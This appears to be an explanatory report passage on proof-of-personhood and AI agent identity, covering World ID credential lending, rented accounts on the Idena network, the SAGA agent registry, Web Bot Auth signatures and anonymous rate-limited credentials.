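A website that relies on World ID has to trust World's count. Anyone can see how many hashes are on the public list, but nobody can tell from a hash whether there is a person behind it. If a corrupt insider or a hacker added 10,000 hashes, the zero-knowledge proofs would hide which hashes they were using, and a poll would count their votes as those of 10,000 people. World could also refuse someone a credential by mistake or under pressure from a government. And Altman runs one of the companies whose models power the agents that websites want to control.

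World denies that it is a "centralizing force". It has published its software development kit, and outside developers can now build apps for using World ID. This makes people less dependent on World's app, but websites still depend on the enrolment process to keep out duplicates and invented people.

Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that people can choose between, for example, a government and a biometric company. Someone rejected by one issuer can then try another, but having several issuers also weakens per-person limits. If a website allows five free requests per credential and accepts three issuers that don't compare records, one person can get fifteen. That is probably acceptable for a free service, but in a close vote, people with three credentials could decide the result.

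### Lending and selling

The cryptography does not prevent people from lending their credentials to others. AgentKit makes lending easier because the lender only has to approve the borrower's wallet, without handing over a phone or a secret. The borrower's agent then counts as the lender's.

Whether renting a credential pays depends on what the credential is worth. AgentLair's three free emails would otherwise cost three cents, so nobody would rent a credential to get them. But if a ticket reseller makes a profit of $150 per ticket and each person may buy two, a rented credential is worth $300. If people rent theirs out for $20, the reseller gains $280 on each one, or $140,000 on 500. A similar market existed on Idena, another network that verifies people, where operators paid members to hand over their accounts.

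A website can check that the person using a World ID is its rightful holder. Zoom's version compares the image the Orb took at enrolment, a new selfie and the video that other people on the call can see. This is a good defence against thieves, but a willing lender can take the selfie for the borrower. Lending is still less convenient, since the lender has to be available whenever the borrower needs them. An agent that works unattended can't pass such a check every time, so a website would probably save it for important steps. World offers developers a tool for this, which pauses an agent until a person verifies.

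Account recovery may also make it riskier to buy a World ID outright, because the seller could recover the account after the sale. Short rentals carry less of this risk because the renter can use the credential immediately.

### Nobody to sue

World hopes AgentKit will become an accountability layer for agents that buy and sell on people's behalf, according to Unchained. A website can hold a person accountable by banning their humanId, which shuts out all of their agents, but AgentKit does not identify anyone who can be made to pay.

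Suppose a verified person's agent advertises a flat that doesn't exist and takes a $2,000 deposit. The website can block the agent's owner, but the only AgentKit information it can give the victim is a wallet address and an anonymous code. To recover the money, the victim needs the name of someone responsible for the agent, and World designed AgentKit so that websites would not learn it. The code may not lead to the fraudster anyway, because the person who approved the wallet may have rented out their credential for $20. Pico claims only that AgentKit proves a human authorised an agent, not that the agent will behave well.

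## Idena, where people were paid to hand over verified accounts

Idena is a blockchain designed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal share of its rewards. It launched in August 2019, and its members had to pass a test every one to three weeks to keep their accounts. Real people took the tests, but by May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts. Some operators paid people to pass the test and kept the rewards.

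Blockchains usually allot influence by computing power or by the money a participant deposits. *Proof-of-Personhood* (Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues) proposed allotting it per person instead. Idena tried this, and *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examined the results. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its token.

### Six puzzles in two minutes

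Idena's puzzles, called flips, show four pictures in two orders, and the person picks the order that tells a story, such as mixing flour into dough and frying it to make pancakes. Members make the flips from random pairs of keywords. The answer that most people choose counts as correct, and Idena discards a flip if fewer than two-thirds agree.

Everyone starts at 15:00 UTC and has less than two minutes to solve six flips. This meets Douceur's condition that everyone take the test at once, and the resource being tested is human attention. A person with one account has 20 seconds for each flip, but a person with ten accounts has only two.

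The limit of one account per person isn't exact. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) noted that an exceptionally able person could pass more than one test. Based on anecdotes, Ohlhaver and colleagues put the maximum at two or, very rarely, three.

Simultaneous tests also don't stop a person from holding one account after another. Idena keeps no iris code or similar record, so it can't recognise someone who closes an account and joins again. In *IIP-12*, the Idena contributor midenaio (2023) described people who did this for profit. They collected a bonus for newcomers, closed the account to withdraw the money, and looked for another invitation. The proposal locked the bonus for ten rounds of testing.

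### What an account earned

Idena paid rewards in its own token. Half went to people who passed the test, and half to those who also ran a node, a computer that helps maintain the blockchain. Between January 2020 and May 2022, an account earned between $1.60 and $98 per round, with a median of $14.

The holder could spend 80% of this at once. The other 20% became a stake, which the holder could withdraw only by closing the account. The stake was meant to discourage account sales, because a seller who handed over the private key could keep a copy and use it to close the account and take the stake. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that this worked during the period they studied.

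Operators got around it by hiring people instead of buying their accounts. Some operators created the keys and gave their recruits altered software that hid the keys, so the recruits had no copy. Other recruits had seen their keys but shared them without understanding what the keys were for.

In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people. The operator paid them in local currency to take the test or to find others who would. An Indonesian operator later built a pool of more than 1,400 accounts and also described paying workers. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part. Ohlhaver and colleagues could not tell whether the children were paid or thought they were playing a game.

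### How the researchers found the operators

The first clue was that many accounts sent their rewards to the same wallet at the same time, and the money then went to an exchange. But Idena could not easily measure the practice, because each account ran its own node with its own internet address.

In March 2021, Idena made pools visible by letting accounts formally delegate to them. Each pool needed only one node and got only one vote. Members no longer had to share their private keys, although the operator received their spendable rewards and could close their accounts. The change also made pools cheaper to run. Renting a server for one node cost about $7 to $10 a month, according to *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022), so an operator with 100 accounts could save $693 to $990 a month.

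Pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022. Over the same period, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in mid-April 2022.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined by hand the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that the operator still held the members' private keys:

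- several accounts joined or left the pool at the same moment or one straight after another;
- accounts sent the operator rewards they had earned before joining the pool;
- the operator received an account's stake after it closed;
- the operator sent rewards to an exchange or a central wallet instead of passing them on to members.

All 31 pools showed the first and third signs, and all but two clearly showed the others. The researchers then treated pools that had sent money to one another as having the same operator, which left 23 operators.

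| May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 23 largest operators | at least 40% | 48% |
| Three largest of these | 19% | 24% |
| Accounts outside any pool | 27% | 18% |

The three largest were the Russian operator, the Indonesian operator and a third that the researchers could not identify.

### What the transactions do not prove

Transactions sent at the same moment are good evidence that one party could sign for several accounts. But the researchers did not check every account, and some people in a pool may have kept control of their keys. The Egyptian pool seems to have included such people, since some members joined at separate times and received money back. Transfers between pools are weaker evidence, because two independent operators could also do business with each other.

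It is harder to establish whether the operators were exploiting people. A member might willingly give an operator a key to avoid looking after it, and the Russian operator said that some people who had left came back. Ohlhaver and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the operators were mostly "puppeteers", because they found no advertisements for key-keeping services and no complaints from customers. They would have expected both if the services were genuine. However, they did not search Idena's own channels systematically, and customers who spoke only Indonesian or Russian might have complained somewhere the researchers did not look.

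This uncertainty matters a lot to the people who took the tests, but less to anyone counting independent parties, because an operator who can sign for 500 accounts can make them act as one party even if all 500 people agreed.

The share of accounts under common control could be higher than 40%. The researchers did not examine another 84 pools with more than 15 accounts, which held 21.5% of the network. These pools had low wallet balances, like the ones already identified. An operator could also have kept some accounts out of any pool to make them look independent.

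### When renting pays

The test showed that a person was present for two minutes, but not who would control the account for the next two weeks. The rewards made it profitable to buy that control.

Let g be what an operator earns from an account before paying its holder, s what the holder expects to earn alone, and w the rent. Both sides gain if

s < w < g.

Suppose tests take place every two weeks and running a node between tests costs $4. A holder acting alone can pay for a node and collect the whole reward, or go without one and collect half. An operator with 100 accounts in one pool pays only 4 cents per account for the node.

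| Reward per account | Informed holder earns alone (s) | Operator earns before rent (g) |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.00 | $1.96 |
| $14 | $10.00 | $13.96 |

Even a holder who understands Idena can therefore gain by renting out an account at any price between the two figures. An honest pool that shared its savings would offer the same benefit.

An operator can earn far more from someone who doesn't know what the account is worth. That person will compare the rent with what other work pays. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so half an hour is worth 36 cents in Indonesia and $1.09 in Russia. If the Indonesian operator paid $1 per test for 1,400 accounts, the profit would have been about $1,400 per round with a reward of $2, and about $18,200 with a reward of $14. Nobody has published what the operators paid.

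Higher rewards do not solve this, because they raise g while s stays at 36 cents for someone who has never heard of the token. Ohlhaver and colleagues expect World ID to face the same pressure if it ever distributes a basic income.

### Repeated tests and penalties

Repeated testing at least forces an attacker to keep paying for each account instead of buying it once. At $1 per test and 26 tests a year, 1,000 rented accounts cost $26,000 a year, whereas phone checks for 1,000 fake accounts cost $260 at the average American price. But the operators who rented accounts on Idena could afford to keep paying, and honest members had to take the test just as often. The test starts at 8 a.m. in San Francisco in summer and at midnight in Tokyo. According to Idena's *FAQ*, people whose disabilities prevent them from solving flips cannot join.

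The stake makes sharing a key risky, because anyone with the key can close the account and take the money. One operator complained of theft after a member apparently obtained the key and took the stake and some of the pool's rewards. Such cases were rare, and members cannot do this if only the operator has the key.

Honest members can lose their stakes too. Under the rules in *IIP-4* (midenaio, 2022), a member with "Verified" status, the level below "Human", loses the whole stake after one failed test. Answers that reach the network too late count as a failure, so a member can lose the stake because of a poor internet connection.

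Cryptographers have proposed another check, in which participants prove that they can use a private key freely and have not committed it to voting a certain way. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that an operator who holds the key can pass this check too. Idena also displayed watermarks during the test to alert recruits, but few left their operators.

### Smaller rewards for extra accounts

The rule of one vote per pool was more effective. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of accounts but 2.4% of votes, while independent accounts held 89% of votes. The independent members could therefore change the rules against the pools' interests. Honest people who shared a node with their family also lost their separate votes.

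Operators could get around this rule because accounts that left a pool regained their votes immediately. *IIP-3* (Zen, 2022) proposed discounting those votes, and accounts then had to wait three rounds to vote again.

In May 2022, Idena began to tie rewards to the stake raised to the power of 0.9. It applied the rule first to part of the test rewards, and a July proposal extended it to rewards for running nodes. Under this formula, an operator who divides a total stake S equally among N accounts has a combined weight of

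N × (S/N)^0.9 = N^0.1 × S^0.9.

Together, 100 accounts have 1.58 times the weight of one account with the same total stake. When every account earned an equal reward, 100 accounts earned 100 times as much as one. The new rule still favours having more accounts, which midenaio acknowledges and presents as a benefit, but an operator now has to stake money on them.

The same requirement applies to honest members. midenaio modelled how the July proposal would have changed rewards for people running their own nodes in one round. The average reward would have fallen from 46 tokens to 44 for the 419 people with the smallest stakes, and risen from 49 to 3,655 for the three with the largest. The change moved rewards away from the pools, but it also departed from the idea that each person should earn the same.

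In June, midenaio (2023) warned in *IIP-11* that someone could still take over the network by paying people to pass the test and running a separate node for each account. The proposed rule ignored votes from accounts with less than 0.5% of the median stake among the 100 richest, a threshold of 323 tokens at the time. Of the 1,639 accounts then on the network, 861 fell below it. About 86% of those already had restricted votes because they were new or belonged to a pool, so the new rule affected roughly 120.

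By then, according to midenaio, the new rewards had ended pools of around 1,400 accounts. The network had also shrunk by about 90% from its peak. Some of that fall came from rented accounts leaving, but the figures don't show how many independent people also left. The latest clear sign that Idena was still running comes from April 2025, when *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) reported that the network had reached 153 rounds.

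### AI models that solve flips

Ohlhaver and colleagues found that bots had not managed to create fake accounts by May 2022. Plesner and colleagues later tested AI models on 11,674 old flips, which people had solved 95.3% of the time. The best single model got 77.9% right without training on flips, and a combination of 15 models got 85.2%. Idena requires a long-run score of 75% for "Verified" status and 92% for "Human" status, so either result, if maintained, would be enough for "Verified" but not "Human" status.

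Those models were from the GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 generation, and current models would probably do better. Idena began adding visual noise to its pictures in August 2022 to confuse image recognition, but the old flips did not have this protection.

The pools may also have made the test easier for AI. Their operators produced flips for many accounts at once and often reused a template, such as a person waking up. In *IIP-7*, midenaio (2022) warned that a model could learn to solve these flips and proposed that members with larger stakes earn more for making extra ones.

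If a model can reliably pass the test, giving the test to everyone at once no longer limits each person to one account. An operator can run a thousand copies of the model during the same two minutes instead of paying a thousand people.

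## SAGA and other schemes that bind each agent to a responsible party

A platform doesn't need a test to distinguish people from software if someone registers each agent and takes responsibility for it. In an earlier example, an agent took a $2,000 deposit on a flat that didn't exist, and AgentKit could give the victim only a wallet address and an anonymous code. A binding scheme would instead link the agent to a person or company whose identity someone had checked.

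### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system (roughly, one user's chat session). They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to identify a specific plane and look up its maintenance history. An agent's ID would combine a unique code with facts such as the company running it, past incidents, and any other instances it has started.

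Those links between instances help investigators trace the responsible user when an agent delegates work. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several others, perhaps at different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The phone company stores each calling agent's ID in its call records. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent, and the AI company's logs show who was using it.

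The police could probably trace the calls through IP addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save them time. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer could also leave out the ID, unless the phone company refused calls without one.

These IDs don't help much with counting parties, because each new chat gets its own ID and one busy user could collect hundreds in a day.

### From a person to a permitted action

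An ID doesn't show what the agent's owner has allowed it to do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add this to OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. Their design uses three signed records, called tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from the login provider and identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent.
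- The delegation token, which the user signs, authorises that agent to act for that person. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different agent.

The delegation token also states what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where to check whether the user has revoked it.

Suppose Maria lets an agent spend up to $600 on a flight and sets the permission to expire on Friday night. On Wednesday the agent tries to buy a $450 ticket. The airline checks the signatures, the price and the date, confirms that Maria hasn't revoked the permission, and sells the ticket. It would refuse a $700 ticket, or any purchase on Saturday. If it didn't check for revocation, it would keep accepting the permission until Friday night even if Maria had revoked it on Tuesday.

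Turning an owner's wishes into rules is harder. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate plain instructions into precise permissions for the owner to review. They prefer rules about resources, such as which files an agent may open, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone tricks the agent. But owners may miss mistakes in a long list of rules, and people who get too many approval requests tend to accept them without reading them.

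Separate permissions can also add up. If Maria gives five agents $600 each, they can spend $3,000 without any of them breaking a rule. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks each purchase against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit, and reserves the amount before letting the agent proceed.

### How SAGA registers people and agents

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built *SAGA*, a system in which a central registrar called the Provider keeps records of users and their agents. Neither Chan and colleagues nor South and colleagues built and tested their designs.

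A user signs up with an email address, a passphrase and a public key certified by an outside authority. A separate identity service confirms that the user is human. The Provider then opens an account, unless that email address already has one.

The user can now register agents. Each agent's name combines the owner's email address with a label, as in "alice@domain.com:calendar_agent". Alice signs the agent's public keys and network address, and the Provider checks that the name and address are unique before adding its own signature. Anyone who contacts the agent can therefore verify that Alice registered it.

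In SAGA, agents cannot register other agents. If an agent copies itself, the copy has the same name, keys and limits as the original, so SAGA doesn't need a rule for whether copies count as separate agents.

Identity services differ in whether they also record a legal name or detect that the same person has signed up with another email address. If a registrar skips identity checks, agents can't be attributed to a responsible party, so the registrar needs oversight.

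### Contact rules and short-lived tokens

Each owner writes a contact policy that lists who may contact their agent. One example policy in *SAGA* allows Alice's calendar agent 15 one-time keys, any other calendar agent at her company 10, and the company's other agents 25. The most specific rule applies, and an agent that matches no rule gets no keys.

An agent needs a one-time key to contact another agent. The receiving agent then issues it a token that expires after a set time or number of requests. With 15 keys and ten requests per token, Alice's calendar agent can make at most 150 requests before the receiving agent's owner has to renew its allowance.

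Larger tokens save time because the caller goes back to the Provider less often. If an agent makes m requests and each token covers Q of them, SAGA adds a total delay of

(R + t) × ⌈m/Q⌉,

where R is the time for a round trip to the Provider, t is the time for the cryptography, and the brackets mean rounding up. Syros and colleagues measured t at about 7 milliseconds. If R is 143 milliseconds, 100 requests take an extra 15 seconds with a new token for each request, 1.5 seconds with ten requests per token, and 0.15 seconds with a single token for all of them. But if someone hijacks an agent that has just received a 100-request token, they can send 100 messages before it has to ask for another key.

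### One harmful message

Suppose Bob's sales agent sends a fake invoice to Alice's email agent.

1. Bob's agent asks the Provider how to reach Alice's. The Provider finds that her contact policy allows it, supplies the address and a one-time key, and deducts the key from Bob's agent's allowance.
2. The two agents check each other's certificates. Alice's agent also checks that the Provider has registered Bob's agent, and issues a token for ten requests in the next hour.
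3. Bob's agent sends the invoice with the token attached. The token is valid, so the message gets through. SAGA controls who may send messages and does not judge their content.
4. Alice spots the fraud and blocks Bob's agent in her contact policy. The Provider stops giving it keys for her agent.
5. Alice complains to the Provider, which can look up the user who registered Bob's agent.

Blocking may not take effect at once. Syros and colleagues write that a token stops working when the victim removes its holder from the contact list, but the checks they describe for each message cover only the token's holder, expiry and request limit. So Bob's agent might still be able to use its remaining nine requests.

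SAGA lets users deactivate only their own agents, so Alice cannot deactivate Bob's. This prevents people from shutting down a competitor's agents, but it leaves other potential victims exposed until they block Bob's agent themselves or the Provider acts. The protocol doesn't specify when the Provider should suspend Bob or tell Alice who he is.

Alice may also have trouble proving what happened. The invoice went directly from one agent to the other, so the Provider has no copy. It can confirm that it gave Bob's agent a key to contact Alice's, but not what Bob's agent wrote. The token doesn't help either, because Alice's own agent created it. A signature on each message, like the ones Web Bot Auth adds to web requests, would be better evidence.

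### What SAGA's tests measured

Syros and colleagues ran eight test agents that tried to get around the rules, for example by using an expired token or one issued to another agent. SAGA stopped seven of them. The eighth had a valid token and could communicate until it reached the token's limits, as intended.

These tests show that the software enforces its rules, but they provide little evidence about attribution because Syros and colleagues assumed that nobody could get past the identity check.

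The team also had three pairs of agents schedule a meeting, prepare an expense report and write a blog post, and all three pairs succeeded. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, or at most 0.6%, even with the two agents and the Provider on three different continents. Registering a user or an agent took the Provider about a fifth of a second, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The identity check may take much longer, but the tests did not measure it.

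### Proving which program is running

Someone who steals a registered agent's key can run a different program under that agent's name. *Binding Agent ID* tries to prevent this with an agent identity that includes a hash of the program, a hash of its settings, and the owner's ID. The owner also stores a facial template, which the agent compares with a new camera image before taking sensitive actions.

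The agent then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the registered program ran with the registered settings and that the face matched. Each proof also confirms the one before it, so nobody can remove or reorder steps without detection. The prototype took the following times on a computer with an Apple M1 chip:

| Step | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 15 s | 14 ms |
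| Agent's settings | 31 s | 28 ms |
| First exchange | 40 s | 43 ms |
| Second exchange | 38 s | 74 ms |
| Third exchange | 38 s | 93 ms |

The proofs for a conversation of three exchanges took about 2 minutes 43 seconds in total to generate. That delay might be acceptable before an agent signs a large contract, but not every time it searches the web. The business on the other side can check each proof in less than a tenth of a second.

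The researchers also measured fees on a test version of Ethereum, where registering an agent used 507,763 units of gas (Ethereum's measure of computation), about 24 times as much as a simple transfer of money.

These tests measured speed and fees, but not how well the face check keeps out impostors or whether a victim could find an agent's owner. The identity check hides the owner's name from other users, so a victim would need whoever did the check to reveal it. A valid proof doesn't mean the agent is honest, since a swindler can register a dishonest program and prove that it ran as written.

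### A proposal without a central registrar

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes that each agent derive its own identifier from a public key. A blockchain records the agent's owner, a hash of its model, and what the owner has authorised.

The proposed system also monitors agents for changes in behaviour that might mean someone has replaced the model. In the paper's example, a trading agent normally takes about 200 milliseconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. The system alerts the owner, Alice, if the response time differs from normal by more than 45 milliseconds (three standard deviations). When it reaches 280 milliseconds, she gets an alert and decides to revoke the agent's permission. A slow network could trigger the same alert, while a replacement model that responded at the usual speed would not.

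Alice's agent may already have submitted a trade, so large trades have to wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so Alice has to send it within the first 44 blocks, or about nine minutes, to stop the trade. She may not manage that if the alert arrives while she is asleep.

The paper offers mathematical proofs and this example, but no working system or experiments. Its theorem called "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" proves only that one agent cannot impersonate another. The proposal relies on registration fees to discourage people from creating many agents. The paper also acknowledges that an owner may use a pseudonym, and that the protocol cannot make anyone pay more than they locked up in advance.

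### When a name leads to compensation

Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. South and colleagues cite the case as evidence that companies may be held responsible for their AI agents. But an airline is an unusually good defendant because it is easy to find, can pay, and has to obey the court.

The victim of the flat fraud may not recover the $2,000 deposit, even if a registrar supplies the owner's name. The owner may have moved since the identity check, or live in a country where the victim would have to bring a new case that costs more than the deposit. An owner with only $300 could not repay it, and if the same agent had taken deposits from 50 people, they would get $6 each.

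The registered owner may also be a stand-in. Idena's operators paid people to hand over verified accounts, and someone could similarly pay a stranger to register an agent. The stranger's passport would be genuine, so the registrar would have no obvious reason to object. A shell company raises the same problem unless the registrar finds out who controls it.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration. The highest requires a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the owner does not pay. A $10,000 bond would cover five of the 50 deposits in full, even if the owner had disappeared.

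The law is also unsettled on whether honest owners are liable for their agents' mistakes. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, someone can be responsible for what their human agent reasonably seemed to have permission to do. South and colleagues note that it is unclear how courts will apply such rules to software that acts independently. A signed delegation would at least reduce this uncertainty. If an airline accepted a $700 purchase on Maria's $600 permission, it would struggle to argue that the agent seemed to have permission.

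### Names without quotas

Knowing who owns an agent does not limit how many agents that person has. SAGA states no maximum per user, and it counts one-time keys separately for each pair of agents.

Suppose Alice allows 25 keys to every agent from her company, and each key yields a token good for ten requests. A colleague with one agent can make 250 requests. If he registers 1,000 agents, all traceable to him, he can make 250,000. Alice's agent might run out of keys first, but then her other colleagues couldn't reach it either. If the Provider allowed each user only five agents, the colleague's limit would be 1,250. If it counted keys per owner, his limit would stay at 250 however many agents he had.

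A quota also requires the registrar to recognise someone who signs up twice, because otherwise a person with ten accounts gets ten quotas. A service that only needs to limit use can apply an anonymous limit per person, like the one AgentKit offers.

In some cases a quota would be unfair. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. If all the objections came from real taxpayers with a right to object, checking who sent each one would not reduce the work.

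### Agents that do not identify themselves

Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, wrote *Know Your Agent* for the heads of public services and established businesses. He recommends that before an agent does anything important, the service verify the operator's signature, confirm that the customer's permission covers the action and is still valid, and apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a request for the customer to confirm.

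The service's own limits matter most when an agent doesn't identify itself. Many agents work through the customer's browser or phone and may look just like the customer. A successful login then shows that someone has access to the account, but not whether a person or an agent is using it. Loosemore therefore recommends receipts and a way to undo actions, which protect customers in either case.

He points to early payment schemes as evidence that signed permissions can work, but doesn't know whether the approach will suit benefits, housing or health. A missed deadline for a benefit may be harder to put right than a mistaken order for shoes, which the seller can usually refund.

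### The loss of anonymity

Binding makes it easier to trace fraud, but also to track people who have done nothing wrong. In South and colleagues' design, the login provider can see which services a person's agents visit. SAGA's Provider cannot see messages, but it can see which agents ask to contact one another. If Alice's agent asks to contact a cancer clinic and then an employment lawyer, those two requests alone reveal a good deal about her.

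A login provider can give each service a different pseudonym for the same person so that services cannot easily compare records, but this hides nothing from the provider. South and colleagues also consider credentials that an agent can present without contacting the provider each time, which would give the provider less to record.

Chan and colleagues suggest that only government authorities might see the user's identity. A shop would see a code, and an investigator could find out whose it was. But a government could misuse that power, and a thief who stole the database could identify everyone in it. They also worry that services might rank users by their agents' records and unfairly turn some people away.

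For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials. They think the case for IDs is strongest where agents make large payments or contact people, and that agents without IDs should still be able to use services, perhaps with lower limits. This seems a reasonable compromise. An agent that searches a public library catalogue can do little harm, so there is little reason to record its owner's name, but someone who pays a deposit to an agent may later need to find its owner.

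### Official plans and the law

Several organisations began work on agent IDs in 2026. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes DNSid, an Innovation Labs design that would tie each agent to an existing domain name. Innovation Labs has submitted the design to the internet's main standards body. Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined its advisory council in July. Domain names are familiar and widely used, but control of one doesn't prove who the owner is or whether they can pay. Innovation Labs belongs to Identity Digital, which runs domain-name registries and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

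In August, Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system for AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the government did not yet have a system shared across its agencies, and that his office planned to begin trials of identity tools in the autumn. Government agencies already know who their staff are, so they can bind each AI agent to a responsible person more easily than a registrar open to the public can.

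A smaller project, *AICID* (2026), gives a lasting identifier and a public profile to AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record is meant to name a human operator whom a journal could contact about an error.

No known law requires owners to register individual AI agents. The law firm Steptoe's August tracker of US federal AI bills (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent. China requires companies to register generative AI services they offer to the public, and treats agents as such services, according to the trade site Forkast. This registration identifies the company offering an agent, but not the customer who tells it what to do.

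The AI AGENT Act, a bill from US Senator Mark Warner, would go further. It would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Agents would have to show websites that they had valid authorisation. In return, platforms with at least 50 million American customers would have to let people's chosen agents act for them (DLA Piper, 2026). The registry would also record those choices, so it could link agents to their users. But the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If Maria's agent bought the wrong ticket, the registry might show that the agent was hers, but a court would still have to decide whether she had to pay for the ticket.

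## Web Bot Auth, anonymous tokens and device-bound identities

The AI AGENT Act would have agents prove their authorisation to websites, but a website first has to recognise an agent. Most automated clients identify themselves with a User-Agent, a line of text that names the software and that anyone can copy. Some operators also publish the internet addresses their software uses, but these lists are hard to rely on because many operators rent their addresses from cloud companies.

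Web Bot Auth adds a signature to each request, so a site can establish which service sent it without taking the sender's word for it (Rijo, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, 2026). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on the protocol in October 2025 (IESG, *WG Action*, 2025). *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, sets out the group's draft.

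### How an agent signs a request

Suppose an AI company runs a shopping agent that visits an online shoe shop.

1. The company generates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. The agent asks the shop for a page. With the request it sends the company's address, the signature, and details such as when the signature expires.
3. The shop fetches the public key from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
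4. The shop checks the signature. If it is valid, the shop attributes the request to the company's address and applies its own rules for that address.

The address is the identifier, so the company can replace its key without losing its record with the shop.

The shop has to record which address each key came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key at their own address, sign with it, and name the AI company's address in the request. A shop that looked up the key without checking its address would accept the signature and blame the AI company for whatever the attacker did.

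The signature must cover the name of the site, but it does not have to cover the page or the content of the message. Someone who obtains a signed request can therefore reuse its signature on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can choose to sign more, including a hash of the content. In the earlier fake invoice example, Alice could use the signature to prove what Bob's agent wrote only if it covered that hash.

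If a thief copies the company's private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its website. Sites that have cached the public key will keep accepting the thief's signatures until they fetch the company's key list again.

### One signature for many users

A valid signature shows that someone with the company's key signed the request, but not how many users or agents the company has or which of them caused the request.

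Suppose the shop allows each address 1,000 requests an hour, and 500 of the company's users send agents there. If they share equally, each user gets two requests. If one user's agents make 900 requests, the other 499 users have 100 between them. The shop can raise the limit, which also helps the heavy user, or block the company, which shuts out all its users. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes the same problem with blocking an AI platform after an attack by one of its customers.

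The company could solve this by giving each user a separate key, but Cloudflare rejects that use of Web Bot Auth because sites could then track each person across the web.

The protocol doesn't prevent whitewashing either, because an operator can abandon an address with a bad record and publish a key at a new one. The draft allows different addresses on the same host, so one host could supply thousands of identifiers. If a site grouped them by domain, the operator would need new domains. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and do not try to prevent whitewashing.

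An operator can also publish a "Signature Agent Card", proposed in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), to state its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. The operator writes this description itself, as with registration files on ERC-8004.

### Who signs, who checks, and how Visa uses it

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's hosted browser for agents began signing requests in 2025. A site can check the signatures itself or have a company that handles its traffic do so. *web-bot-auth*, an independent explainer, lists Cloudflare among the companies that check signatures.

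Most web requests still carry no signature. The share of agents that sign is harder to establish, partly because much of the data on AI traffic belongs to companies that sell protection against bots. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, writes that every major AI platform now includes an agent-driven browser, but cautions that his traffic figures come from vendors' own networks.

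Payment networks have a stronger reason to check, since a shop wants to know whether the software at its checkout is a customer's assistant or a fraudster's script. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, with a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Visa approves the agents and makes their public keys available to shops. An agent can also pass on information that helps a shop recognise a returning customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay also builds on Web Bot Auth.

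Visa's approval is harder to get than a bare signature, which only requires an operator to publish a new key. But approving an AI company does not limit how much each customer buys. If a reseller places 500 orders through an approved assistant, all 500 carry valid signatures from the same company. The shop has to limit orders by customer, payment card or delivery address.

### A hundred anonymous requests

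A site can use anonymous credentials to limit each user's requests without learning who they are. Cloudflare's proposal starts from Privacy Pass, a system of single-use tokens. A user who logs in to an AI platform can get, say, 100 tokens an hour from an issuer. The issuer signs each token blindly, so it can't recognise the token when the user's agent later spends it at a website. The website checks the signature and refuses any token it has seen before.

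An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) replaces the batch of tokens with one credential that the holder can use a fixed number of times. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, specify how it works. The user's software keeps a secret and numbers each use. For every request it calculates a tag, which works like World ID's nullifier but also includes the number of the use:

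tag = F(secret, context, i),

where F is a one-way function, the context might be the website and the current hour, and i is the number of the use. The agent sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is genuine and that i is within the limit, but hides i itself.

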